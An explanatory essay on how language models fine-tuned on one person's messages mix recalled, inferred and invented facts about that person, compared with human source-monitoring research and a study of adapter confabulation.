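# Telling recalled training facts from confabulation in personalized language models

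## Told, inferred and invented facts in a model trained on one person's data

A personalized language model is one adapted to a single person, usually to write in that person's style or answer questions about their life. A common way to build one is to continue training an existing model on the person's messages, notes and chats. The model can then make claims about the person without a source document in its prompt. Some of these claims appeared in the data, some are inferred from it, and some have no basis in it. The wording of an answer gives little indication of which kind of claim it contains. People have a similar problem with their own memories, and psychologists call the judgment of where a memory came from source monitoring.

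A model is trained on three years of messages, notes and chats from Ingrid, a fictional user. In one message she wrote "I moved to Lyon in March". When a friend later asks the model to introduce her, it outputs "Ingrid lives in Lyon, speaks French and has two children." Her move to Lyon is in the data. Her speaking French is not, but it is a fair guess about someone who has moved to Lyon. The two children have no basis in the data.

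### How one person's text gets into the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that came next more probable. If the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.001 after "I moved to", the training loss on that token is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If a few passes over Ingrid's messages raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training makes these changes by slightly shifting a great many weights, which the model also uses for every other prediction, and it does not store the sentence as a separate record.

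Fine-tuning applies this procedure to an existing model, called the base model. Changing every weight for every user would be expensive, so developers often freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Small Is Enough* (2026), which uses adapters to turn AI-edited text back into a user's own style, gives the formula W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where W is the original weight matrix, W′ is the adapted one, B and A are thin trainable matrices, r is their rank and α sets the size of the change. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter adds only 128,000.

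The personal part of the training can be very small. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training two adapters in sequence. A server first trains one for the task on many users' data, then the phone trains the second on a single user's history, with each past record as one training example.

In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each of 150 people on the web pages in that person's search history. On unseen pages from the same person's history, the adapter lowered the loss by 0.380 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. On other people's pages, it lowered the loss by 0.273. The adapter therefore learned something specific to the person, but roughly 70% of the improvement also applied to other people's pages.

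The model's weights don't include a record of which documents shaped them. Measuring exactly what each message contributed would require retraining the model once per message, leaving that message out, and comparing the result with the original. Even that can mislead, because if Ingrid mentions Lyon in forty messages, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

Researchers therefore estimate the effect of removal mathematically, using influence functions, and their results show that an answer can depend only loosely on the sentence that states it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for a model with 8 billion weights. Their method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answer, but keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Many influential passages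 only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, examined the ten most influential sentences for each of a set of facts linking two things, such as Paris and France. Only 19% of the sentences mentioned both things, and 66% mentioned just one. Both studies concern models trained from scratch on general text. An adapter trained on one person's data may well be easier to trace, but it also has no index linking its answers to the training sentences behind them.

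If a model reads Ingrid's notes in its prompt instead of being trained on them, she can check its claims against the notes. A search step picks out the relevant notes, the software can log which ones it picked, and Ingrid can open them. ChatGPT does something similar. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a list of sources may appear under a reply, showing the past chat, saved memory or file that contributed to it. OpenAI adds that the list may not show every factor, and a model can still include unsupported claims among supported ones.

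### Three kinds of claim, and the separate question of truth

A told fact is a fact about the person that appears in the training data, in any wording. An inferred fact is one that the model derives from told facts and general knowledge but that does not appear in the data. An invented fact is a claim that the data neither contain nor support.

The line between inference and invention is the hardest to draw. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave language models three statements by a user, asked for things like a dating profile or a description of the user's home, and sorted each claim in the output into one of four classes. "Grounded" claims restate what the user said. "Reasonable" claims add one common-sense step, such as inferring that someone up at 4 a.m. watching anime might be a night owl. "Stereotype" claims are based on the user's group, such as assuming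 that a software engineer lives in a modern, functional apartment, and "fabricated" claims have no basis. The scheme is workable, but the boundaries between classes are blurry. A human annotator agreed with the model that did the sorting on 89.8% of 400 claims, and most disagreements were between neighboring classes.

Grounded claims count as told, reasonable claims as inferred, and fabricated claims as invented. Stereotypes are hard to classify because the model starts from a told fact but then generalizes about a group. If the model was told that Ingrid moved to Lyon, "Ingrid speaks French" also relies partly on a generalization, since plenty of people move there without knowing the language. It counts as inferred because the move makes it much more likely that she speaks French. "Ingrid's apartment has exposed beams" would count as invented, even if some apartments in Lyon have them.

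Confabulation means producing an inferred or invented claim as if from memory, with no intent to deceive. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a narrower usage that covers random but plausible output and excludes errors a model repeats consistently. The wider sense fits personal data better, because a model could invent the same two children for Ingrid every time.

None of these definitions mentions truth. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for keeping the two questions apart in general. Their example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 the answer was wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games in between, but it still agreed with the training data. They would not call it a hallucination. For Ingrid, the two questions give four combinations:

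| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Told** | "Ingrid lives in Lyon." She wrote that she had moved there, and she had. | "Ingrid has run a marathon." She wrote this to a running club, but she had dropped out at kilometer 30. |
| **Not told** | "Ingrid has a brother." She does, but nothing in the data points to it. The model made a lucky guess. | "Ingrid has two children." Nobody wrote this, and she has none. |

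"Ingrid speaks French" belongs in the bottom row whether or not it is true. She does speak French, so the inference is correct, but it is still an inference. Sun and colleagues also classified each claim using only the user's three statements, and separately checked it against the user's full profile.

A fact can also be in the training data without being the reason for the model's answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the text supported. It got about 660 right. They then removed the sentences supporting those 660 facts and trained a second model on what remained. The second model missed 261 of them but still got about 400 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the test asked the models to rank a fixed list of candidates, which rewards good guessing. Still, a model trained on Ingrid's data could output "Lyon" mostly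 because of her many complaints about a Lyon tram line, and very little because of the message about the move.

A model can also fail to produce a fact that is in its training data. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They switch off step-by-step reasoning for this test because the model could use it to infer the answer or make an educated guess. They classify a fact as "inference without encoding" if the model fails to complete it in the original passage and gets it right only with reasoning. Their facts come from Wikipedia, but "speaks French" would be a natural candidate for this category.

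### Hard cases of "told"

Paraphrase causes trouble because most formal definitions of training data membership depend on wording. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with a training text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts any sequence within a set distance of a training sequence, on the ground that the model has in effect seen the content of a near-duplicate. Both rules make sense for copied text but go wrong on facts, which have to be compared by meaning. "I moved to Lyon in May" differs from Ingrid's message by one word and contradicts it, while "Since spring I've had an address on the Rhône" says nearly the same thing as her message with almost none of its wording.

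Judging facts by meaning requires deciding what a sentence entails, or strictly implies. "Ingrid changed her city in March" more or less follows from the meaning of the words in her message, so it counts as told. "Ingrid lives in France" requires the outside knowledge that Lyon is in France, so it is an inference, though a very safe one. Even "Ingrid lives in Lyon" assumes that she has not moved again. Treating it as told is a convention, which is reasonable as long as the date of the message stays attached. Chang and colleagues found that annotators have the same difficulty when they checked by hand whether passages entailed a fact. In 54% of the labeling errors they found, the passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it.

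If Ingrid moves to Grenoble in October, "Ingrid lives in Lyon" still counts as told, but it is now false. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a user who mentions being in Singapore and gets Singapore restaurant tips long after flying home. A model can still correctly use the old statement as history. *PACMI* (2026), a study of outdated memories, penalizes an answer only when it presents the old state as current.

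Memory stores outside the model can handle this by closing the old entry when a new one arrives. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, compared stores with and without this step. In a store that left every version active, 70.3% of assembled prompts contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. In a store that closed old values, none of 1,200 prompts did. Their test data revise most facts on purpose, so the problem would be milder in ordinary use. An adapter has no entry to close. The Lyon and Grenoble messages change the same weights, and the Lyon messages started several months earlier. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, also found that models that can identify a memory as out of date do not necessarily use the new information.

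Other people's remarks are the messiest case, because chats are full of them. If Ingrid's friend Tomas writes "Ingrid hates flying", the claim about Ingrid is told, even though it comes from Tomas, who may be wrong. If Tomas writes "I hate flying" and the model attributes this to Ingrid, the claim about her is invented, even though almost every word is in the data. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) points out that in meeting transcripts, a missing word only loses information, while crediting a word to the wrong speaker can assign a preference or a commitment to the wrong person.

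Developers can reduce the risk by computing the training loss only over the user's own words, as *Small Is Enough* does for its rewriting task. In a chat, Tomas's messages would then be context for Ingrid's replies, and the model would not be trained directly to reproduce his messages. It would still learn from replies like "same here", whose meaning depends on what Tomas wrote.

### Reading the numbers

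Most tests of where a claim came from give higher scores to claims that look more like training data. Suppose three told statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three statements absent from the data score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each told statement with each absent one gives nine pairs, and the told statement has the higher score in seven of them. The AUC is that share, 7/9 or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports an earlier finding that most membership tests on large models barely beat a coin flip, meaning their AUCs are only slightly above 0.5.

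Acting on a score requires a cut-off. The true-positive rate is the share of told statements that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of absent statements that do. If Ingrid checks 1,000 statements and 100 of them are in her data, a test with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of only 10% flags 80 told statements and 90 absent ones, so more than half of its "found in your data" verdicts are wrong.

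Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives 80% confidence to 50 answers is well calibrated at that level if 40 are right, and overconfident if only 30 are. Calibration normally concerns whether answers are true. A model could guess the languages of people who have moved abroad with 90% confidence and be right nine times in ten, but its confidence would not indicate whether any of them had mentioned a language.

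### Why it matters to the user

If Ingrid wants to correct the marathon claim, she can delete or amend the message it came from before someone retrains the adapter. Deleting the message alone does not change the trained weights. Even with ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. If the model had wrongly inferred from where she lives that she spoke French, the message about where she lives would still be true, and deleting it would remove a correct fact. The model invented the two children, so she has no message to delete. Her best option is probably to add a statement that she has no children and hope the model learns it in training.

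Sometimes a user needs to know whether a fact came from their own data. If Ingrid asks whether she ever told her landlord that she would leave by June, an answer that merely fits her plans is useless as evidence of what she wrote. It may also change what she remembers. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno in which people watched a short clip of a car accident and then read a summary of it. When a detail in the summary was wrong, their memory of the clip shifted toward the text. I expect Ingrid's memory to shift more easily, because she would be asking about a conversation from months or years ago, while they had watched the clip only shortly before.

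## How people judge where a memory came from, and how they go wrong

Psychologists use the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993, to explain mix-ups like the one in the car-accident experiment. According to the framework, memories are not labeled with their source, so people work it out as they remember, using whatever details come to mind, and can get it wrong without noticing.

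### How people work out a source

The 1993 framework grew out of Johnson and Carol Raye's 1981 work on how people separate memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. They called this reality monitoring. Ingrid does it when she tries to work out whether she told her landlord she would leave by June or only meant to say so. The 1993 framework also covers other pairs of sources. The HED Task Catalog's *Source Memory Task*, a reference entry on how psychologists test this ability, adds external source monitoring (did Tomas say it, or her brother?) and internal source monitoring (did she say it aloud, or only think it?).

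*Monitoring what is real*, a study of reality monitoring errors, lists several kinds of detail that people use to judge where a memory came from: place and time, sensory qualities such as color and pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of their own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

Traces of thinking are especially useful for reality monitoring. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia article, that memories of imagined events tend to contain less detail about sight, sound, time and place than memories of real ones, and more about the effort of imagining. If Ingrid remembers trying different phrasings of the sentence to her landlord but doesn't remember a reply, she probably only planned it. These differences hold only on average, since some dreams are more vivid than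 some waking events.

People also infer where a memory came from by considering which source would make sense. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. They can decide this without remembering reading it. This works well when newspapers print what people expect of them, but goes wrong when the statement appeared in a conservative paper.

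People make most source judgments quickly and without noticing. They can also check more slowly, by searching for further memories and reasoning about them. Johnson and Mitchell describe someone who has a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People tend to make the slower check when a mistake would be serious. Even a quick source judgment takes longer than recognition. When experimenters controlled how long people had to respond to a word, people recognized the word sooner than they could tell whether they had seen a picture of it or imagined one.

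Because correct and incorrect judgments come from the same process, the framework predicts more errors when something makes an imagined event more like a perceived one. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded people tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later, those who had imagined few qualities could tell the tasted fruits from the imagined ones, while those who had imagined many tended to believe they had tasted the imagined fruits too.

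People can also mistake an imagined event for a real one when it shares details with real memories. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled one they really had seen, and that these errors increased with the number of similar objects. Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found a similar effect across the senses. People more often falsely remembered seeing an event when they had both heard it and separately pictured it than when they had done only one. By analogy, an invented detail about Ingrid's life in Lyon might be harder to catch than one about a city she never mentions, because so many real messages resemble it.

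### Remembering what nobody said

People sometimes remember an inference as something they heard, which is the human error closest to an inferred fact. Johnson and Mitchell describe a 1973 experiment by Johnson, John Bransford and a colleague in which people heard "The man dropped the delicate glass pitcher on the floor." Many later remembered hearing that the man *broke* the pitcher, a good inference that nobody had stated. Expectations about places have a similar effect. In a 1981 study by William Brewer and James Treyens, people who had waited briefly in an office tended to remember books, though the office had none, and to forget that it contained a skull.

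Word lists make the error easy to measure. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a procedure that James Deese had published in 1959 and almost everyone had ignored. An experimenter reads out words associated with *sleep*, such as *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired* and *dream*, but not *sleep* itself. In the first experiment, 36 students heard six such lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered after each one, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the real words and also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Other wrong words turned up for only 14% of the lists, so the students weren't guessing freely.

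The students then rated printed words by how sure they were of having heard them:

| Type of word | Judged "heard" | Sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| Really read out | 86% | 75% |
| The missing word (such as *sleep*) | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, not read out | 21% | close to 0% |
| Unrelated, not read out | 2% | close to 0% |

A second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words, raised false recall to 55%. The students also had to say whether they *remembered* hearing each word, for instance by recalling the speaker's voice or the word before it, or merely *knew* that it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, they claimed to remember 72% of the missing words they recognized, the same share as for words that had been on the lists. Their answers therefore did not separate false memories from real ones.

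Trying to recall a list after hearing it raised students' false recognition of the missing words from 72% to 81%. A student who had written *sleep* during recall had a real memory of producing the word, which is easy to mistake for a memory of hearing it.

Roediger and McDermott suggest that people think of *sleep* while they listen, perhaps without noticing, and later mistake their own thought for a word the speaker said. Deese's data fit this well. The more often the words on a list made other people think of the missing word, the more often listeners falsely recalled it, with a correlation of 0.87. A list built around *butterfly* produced no false recall, because its words rarely bring butterflies to mind. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott later tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and also found large differences between them. The strongest lists produced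 false memories in 60% or more of the people who heard them.

The effect is not in much doubt, and Miller and Wolford (1999) called the procedure reliable and easy to use. But they questioned the explanation, arguing that people may need less evidence to accept a word that fits a list's theme. If that is right, some of these errors are closer to educated guesses than to false memories. *Critical lure source details are “correctly” attributed to both directly related and mediated lists* describes an experiment that reduced these errors. People who studied each word for what set it apart from the others recognized more of the words on the list and fewer of the related words missing from it.

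### Suggestions, forced answers and imagined childhoods

In the word lists, the false item comes from the listener's own mind, but it can also come from someone else, as in the misinformation effect. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed slides of a car hitting a pedestrian to 1,242 people over five experiments and a pilot study. They then misled some of them, for instance with a question that mentioned a yield sign when the slide had shown a stop sign. In the best-known comparison, 75% of people whose question matched the slide later picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question did not match.

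These errors depend partly on how the experimenter asks the question. In a yes/no test, a person who recognizes the yield sign may answer "yes" without considering where they came across it. In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson found that people made fewer such errors when the test asked them to name the source of each item. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* repeated the comparison with 128 older adults, who generally find source judgments harder than students do. They looked at a picture and then read a description of it, and half of them read a version with false details. The misled group was more likely than the others to say on a yes/no test that the false details had been in the picture, but did no worse than the others on a source test.

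Asking people about the source of a memory doesn't always help. In other experiments, people still attributed some suggested details to the original event, and they also recalled the true details less well. The suggestion had apparently weakened the original memory as well as confusing its source, and a later question can't recover a lost detail.

People can also mislead themselves if someone insists on an answer. Maria Zaragoza and colleagues showed people a film clip, asked about things that had not happened in it, and required them to answer even if they had to make something up. A week later, some participants remembered their made-up answers as part of the film, especially if the interviewer had told them the answer was right. These participants had known at first that they were inventing, but by then they had forgotten this and remembered only the answer. Psychologists call this forced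 confabulation, and Arnould's dictionary entry, *source monitoring framework*, includes it among the errors the framework explains.

In imagination inflation, imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened to them, even without a false report or a forced answer. Garry, Manning and Loftus (1996), in *Imagination inflation*, asked people how confident they were that various events had happened to them in childhood, later had them imagine some of those events, and then asked again. For one event, breaking a window with a hand, confidence rose in 24% of the people who had imagined it and in 12% of those who had not.

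Researchers dispute how large these childhood effects are and whether they are effects on memory at all. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, reviewed the research and separated three things that earlier studies had often counted together as "memory": believing that an event happened, having an experience of recalling it, and being confident that the experience is accurate. In 11 of 17 tests, imagining an event significantly raised people's belief that it had happened, but the increase was small, and on average people still thought the event probably hadn't happened. Stronger methods, such as false testimony from relatives or doctored photographs, led 47% of people to have some experience of recalling the false event, but only 15% had what the reviewers would count as a full memory.

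Their review also describes a Dutch study of the murder of the politician Pim Fortuyn, in which two-thirds of participants appeared to remember film footage that does not exist. Closer questioning showed that in 80% of those cases, participants believed the footage existed but didn't remember seeing it, so only about 13% of all participants had anything like a false memory. If people use "I remember" this loosely about themselves, the same words in a language model's output are weak evidence of where a claim came from.

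### Familiar, but from where?

A name can seem familiar because it is famous or because you read it on a list yesterday. Larry Jacoby and colleagues used this in 1989 to separate familiarity from memory of a source, in an experiment that Bjork and Bjork (2003) describe in *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*. People read aloud a list of made-up or obscure names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They then judged whether various names were famous, knowing that none of the names on the first list were. Anyone who remembered reading a name on that list could therefore rule it out.

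When the test came right away, people judged 12% of the obscure names they had read to be famous, compared with 21% of new obscure names. They were using their memory of the list to reject names. A day later the pattern had reversed, and people judged 16% of the old names and 8% of the new ones to be famous. The old names still seemed familiar, but people had forgotten why, and fame was a reasonable explanation.

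Distraction has the same effect as a day's delay. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had 64 students read a mixture of famous and obscure names. Half of the students also listened for runs of three odd numbers as they read. These distracted students later recognized 43% of the names they had read, against 65% for the others, and more often claimed to recognize new ones. But distraction made no difference to familiarity, as both groups called 25% of the obscure names they had read famous, against 13% or 14% of the new obscure ones. In later experiments the first list again held only obscure names, and the students knew it. Those who had read the list with full attention could use that knowledge to reject names, while those who had been distracted called the old names famous more often than new ones.

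Bjork and Bjork then tested what happens when people try to forget. An experimenter showed 48 students a list of obscure names, then told half of them that the list was a mistake and they should forget it, and the other half to keep remembering it. The students told to forget later called 52% of the listed names famous, compared with 36% in the other group. The groups barely differed on new obscure names, at 21% and 19%. The instruction to forget made it harder to recall which list a name came from, but did not make the name less familiar.

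Familiarity is probably the nearest human counterpart to a high token probability. Fine-tuning on Ingrid's messages makes "Lyon" more probable after "Ingrid lives in", just as reading a name makes it more familiar, and neither increase shows what caused it. The comparison is limited because people who read the names with full attention usually also remembered the list itself, and could use that memory to correct their first impression. It is not known whether a fine-tuned model has anything like that second memory.

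### Confabulation after brain damage

Healthy people in the experiments get some details wrong, but some patients with damage to the front of the brain recount whole false episodes and believe them. A hospital patient may describe in detail a business meeting they believe they attended yesterday, or get dressed to go to one. Johnson and Mitchell list confabulation, along with delusions and hallucinations, among the severe disruptions of source monitoring that frontal damage can cause. There are at least two explanations for confabulation.

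Johnson's explanation extends the account of ordinary errors. Everyone's mind produces stray images, associations and half-remembered scenes, and healthy people reject most of them because they lack detail, conflict with other memories or seem unlikely. Brain scans show activity in frontal regions when healthy people make source judgments. On this view, frontal damage weakens the checking, so patients accept on little evidence what other people would reject. Damage to the hippocampus, which binds the features of an event together, can add to the problem. If the hippocampus fails to bind a remark to the person who made it, even a careful check will find little evidence of who said it.

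Armin Schnider, a Swiss neurologist, studies patients who act on their confabulations. One, a 58-year-old woman, insisted that she had to leave the hospital to feed her baby, who was by then over 30. Schnider noticed that many such stories go back to real events. In his main experiment, patients watch a long series of pictures and pick out the ones that repeat. They later see the same pictures in a new order and must pick out only repeats within the new series. Patients who act on confabulations can do well in the first round, but in the second they wrongly pick out many pictures that they had previously seen only in the first. Other patients with severe memory loss make far fewer of these errors. Schnider concludes that part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, normally suppresses memories irrelevant to the present before the person is aware of their content, and that without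 this filter patients mistake old memories for current reality.

The explanations overlap. People judge a memory's source partly by when the event happened, so Johnson's framework could describe the picture experiment as a failure to judge time. Schnider argues that the filter works too early and too fast to be a judgment about a memory's details. His account fits the woman with the baby better, and it explains why patients act on what they say. It is less useful for explaining a story with no basis in the patient's past, which Johnson's account explains easily.

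The claim by Ingrid's model about two children resembles the errors in Johnson's account, where nothing stops a plausible invention. Its claim that "Ingrid lives in Lyon", made after she moved to Grenoble, resembles the errors in Schnider's account, because it was once true and is only out of date. A neurologist might call both claims confabulation, although the Lyon claim still counts as told. The parallel is limited because the patients have lost an ability they once had, while a model may make the same errors without ever having had that ability.

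### Separating memory from guessing

A person who names the correct source may have guessed it rather than remembered it. *Does sleep benefit source memory?* points out that researchers often just count correct source answers, a count that mixes memory for the item, memory for its source, and guessing. In 1990 William Batchelder and David Riefer published a multinomial model that separates the three. A multinomial model predicts how often people give each of several possible answers.

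Suppose that Clara, a friend of Ingrid and Tomas, reads 100 remarks by each of them in a group chat. A week later she sees those 200 remarks mixed with 100 new ones, and for each she answers "Ingrid", "Tomas" or "new". The model treats her answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability D, she detects that she has read the remark before.
2. If she detects it, then with probability d she also remembers who wrote it. If she doesn't remember, she guesses "Ingrid" with probability a and otherwise "Tomas".
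3. If she doesn't detect it, she still guesses that she has read it with probability b, and then guesses "Ingrid" with probability g. Otherwise she answers "new".

There are three ways for her to answer "Ingrid" to a remark that Ingrid wrote, and their probabilities add up:

P("Ingrid" | Ingrid wrote it) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

The first term is real memory of the source. In the second, Clara knows the remark but guesses the writer, and in the third she guesses everything. If Tomas wrote the remark, the first term drops out, because remembering the writer would lead her to answer "Tomas". Here are her answers:

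| Who wrote the remark | "Ingrid" | "Tomas" | "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 52 | 8 | 40 |
| Tomas | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| Nobody in the chat (new) | 16 | 4 | 80 |

The usual score is the share of remarks Clara recognized as old that she also credited to the right person. It is 52 out of 60 (87%) for Ingrid's remarks and 28 out of 60 (47%) for Tomas's, so Clara seems to remember Ingrid's remarks far better.

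The model gives a different answer. We can start with the new remarks, because Clara can only guess about them. She claimed to have read 20 of the 100, so b = 0.2, and she credited 16 of those 20 to Ingrid, so g = 0.8. She answers "new" to an old remark only if she fails to detect it and doesn't guess that it is old, so (1 − D) × 0.8 = 0.4, which gives D = 0.5. The rates of "Ingrid" answers for the two writers' remarks differ only by Dd, so Dd = 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20 and d = 0.4. Putting these values into the formula for Tomas's remarks gives 0.3a + 0.08 = 0.32, so a = 0.8.

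So when Clara recognizes a remark, she remembers who wrote it 40% of the time, whether it was Ingrid or Tomas. The gap between 87% and 47% comes entirely from her habit of answering "Ingrid" when she doesn't know. Of her 52 correct "Ingrid" answers, about 20 rest on memory of the writer, 24 on recognizing the remark and guessing the writer, and 8 on guessing alone. If she had no memory of who wrote what but kept the same habits, she would still attribute 80% of the Ingrid remarks she called old to Ingrid.

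This calculation assumes that D and d are the same for both writers. Some assumption like this is needed because the full model has seven unknowns and the table has only six independent numbers. The model also treats each step as all-or-nothing, but real memories can be faint, so some researchers prefer graded measures. A later version by Ute Bayen and colleagues adds the ability to recognize a new item as new, as when Clara thinks "I would have remembered that."

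Researchers have used that version to study how expectations affect source judgments. According to *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*, stereotypes and general knowledge seem to change how people guess a source, not how well they remember it. People also guess in proportion to how often they have encountered each source, so if Ingrid had written most of the chat, Clara would have good reason to guess "Ingrid". Similarly, if a model trained on Ingrid's messages attributes nearly every claim about her to those messages, it will be right about most of the told facts, but that score will not be evidence that it can distinguish them from other claims.

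### Cues that a language model might or might not have

The table below lists each human cue, the errors that come with it, and a question about what a language model would need to have a counterpart. Some of these questions already have partial answers, since researchers have given language models reality-monitoring tests and looked for internal traces of training.

| Human cue | Typical error | What would a language model need? |
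|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail | People who imagine a taste vividly believe they tasted it. | Does training on a sentence leave an internal trace that the model's own inventions lack? |
| Time, place and speaker | People credit a detail from a question to the event itself. | Do the weights link a fact to the date, chat and sender of the message it came from, and can the model use the link? |
| Traces of one's own thinking | *Sleep* comes to mind so easily that listeners think they heard it. | Does deriving "Ingrid speaks French" produce different internal activity from recalling that she wrote it? |
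| Familiarity | An obscure name seems famous the next day. | Can the model separate what became probable through Ingrid's data from what was already probable in the base model? |
| Plausibility | Visitors remember books in an office that had none. | Can the model separate "Ingrid wrote this" from "this is usually true of people like Ingrid"? |
| A slower check against other memories | Under pressure to answer, people invent something and later remember it as real. | Can the model find told facts that contradict its answer, and does finding them change the answer? |
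| Relevance to the present | A patient sets out to feed a baby who grew up long ago. | Does the model have any information about which of two conflicting told facts is newer? |

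## What a model stores and makes up when trained on one person's history

A model with an adapter for one person can recall many of the facts it was trained on and still be very bad at recognizing which facts are missing. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) provides the most direct evidence by comparing adapters with a system that looks facts up in the person's history.

### Fifty invented people

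Claude wrote a backstory of about 3,000 characters for each of 50 fictional people. Deng then trained one adapter per person on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 20 passes over about 12 question-and-answer pairs about the backstory. The retrieval system used the same base model without an adapter. It searched the backstory for the five most relevant passages and put them in the prompt, with an instruction to answer "no, we have not discussed that" if the passages were irrelevant.

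Each system answered 12 questions per person. Six were about facts in the backstory, such as the city where the person lives. The other six were about plausible things the backstory never mentions, such as a peanut allergy. For those, the right answer was that the subject had not come up.

| System | Recalled facts in the history | Correctly denied missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
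| Retrieval, with the instruction to say no | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% (or 56.3%) | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with a similar instruction | 70.7% (or 42.0%) | 53.3% |

The paper gives two sets of recall figures for the adapters, one in its main results and a lower one in an appendix, and does not explain the difference. In both sets, the adapters recalled more than retrieval did, but they almost never said no when asked about a missing fact. Telling the model to say no when unsure closed about half of the gap with retrieval on missing facts, but lowered recall by either 3 or 14 points, depending on which figures are right.

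The result also held on a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B, where adapters denied 3.0% of missing facts and retrieval denied 96.7%. The instruction helped less there, raising the adapters' rate only to about 18%.

I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The base model denied only 9.7% of missing facts before any training, so the adapters failed to fix the problem but did not create it. Deng calls the adapters' wrong answers confabulation but does not count how many were specific inventions rather than vague or off-topic answers.

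The last column also makes retrieval look better than it was, because a system that answered no to every question would score 100% on missing facts. A backstory of 3,000 characters is roughly 750 tokens, so five passages of 256 tokens should have covered nearly all of it. The system still failed on almost two-thirds of the facts in the backstory, probably because it answered no too readily.

Some correct denials may also reflect how a question was phrased rather than what was in the history. Deng trained a simple classifier on the wording of the questions alone, and it could tell questions about facts in the history from questions about missing ones 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A larger classifier reached 89%.

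Deng measured style separately, with other adapters trained on stories by 50 amateur fiction writers. On Qwen3-4B, an adapter made the real endings of unseen stories about 1.6 times as probable per token as the base model did. Retrieval raised the probability by only 6%, and putting the writer's full history in the prompt raised it by 8%. On Llama, though, adapters had almost no advantage over retrieval. A model can sound like Ingrid without being reliable about her life, but this study doesn't show that in a single adapter, because Deng trained the style and fact adapters on data from different people.

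Deng also tried real data, training adapters to predict the star ratings in people's product reviews. The adapters were right 31.5% of the time, while always guessing five stars would have been right 59.5% of the time. Deng attributes the low accuracy to formatting, because accuracy rose to 100% when the model could output only a digit from 1 to 5. But formatting can't be the whole explanation, since almost 80% of the original answers were already single digits. Fixing the rest could have raised accuracy to about 52% at most. In any case, predicting a rating is a different task from recalling a fact.

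### Why the adapters rarely say no

Deng's explanation is that every question in the training data had an answer. The adapters learned those answers almost perfectly, but no example taught them to respond that something had never come up.

Earlier work suggests that a model can better tell which topics came up in a person's history if its training also includes questions about topics that did not. In *On the Way to LLM Personalization*, Magister, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) trained a single adapter on 100 short conversations rewritten as questions and answers. When all the training questions were about things in the conversations, the model answered yes to everything. They then added questions about related topics that had not come up, with "no" as the answer. The new model correctly answered yes to 71% of new questions about topics that had come up and no to 92% of those about topics that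 had not. Its overall accuracy was 81.5%, close to the 83.5% of the best retrieval system.

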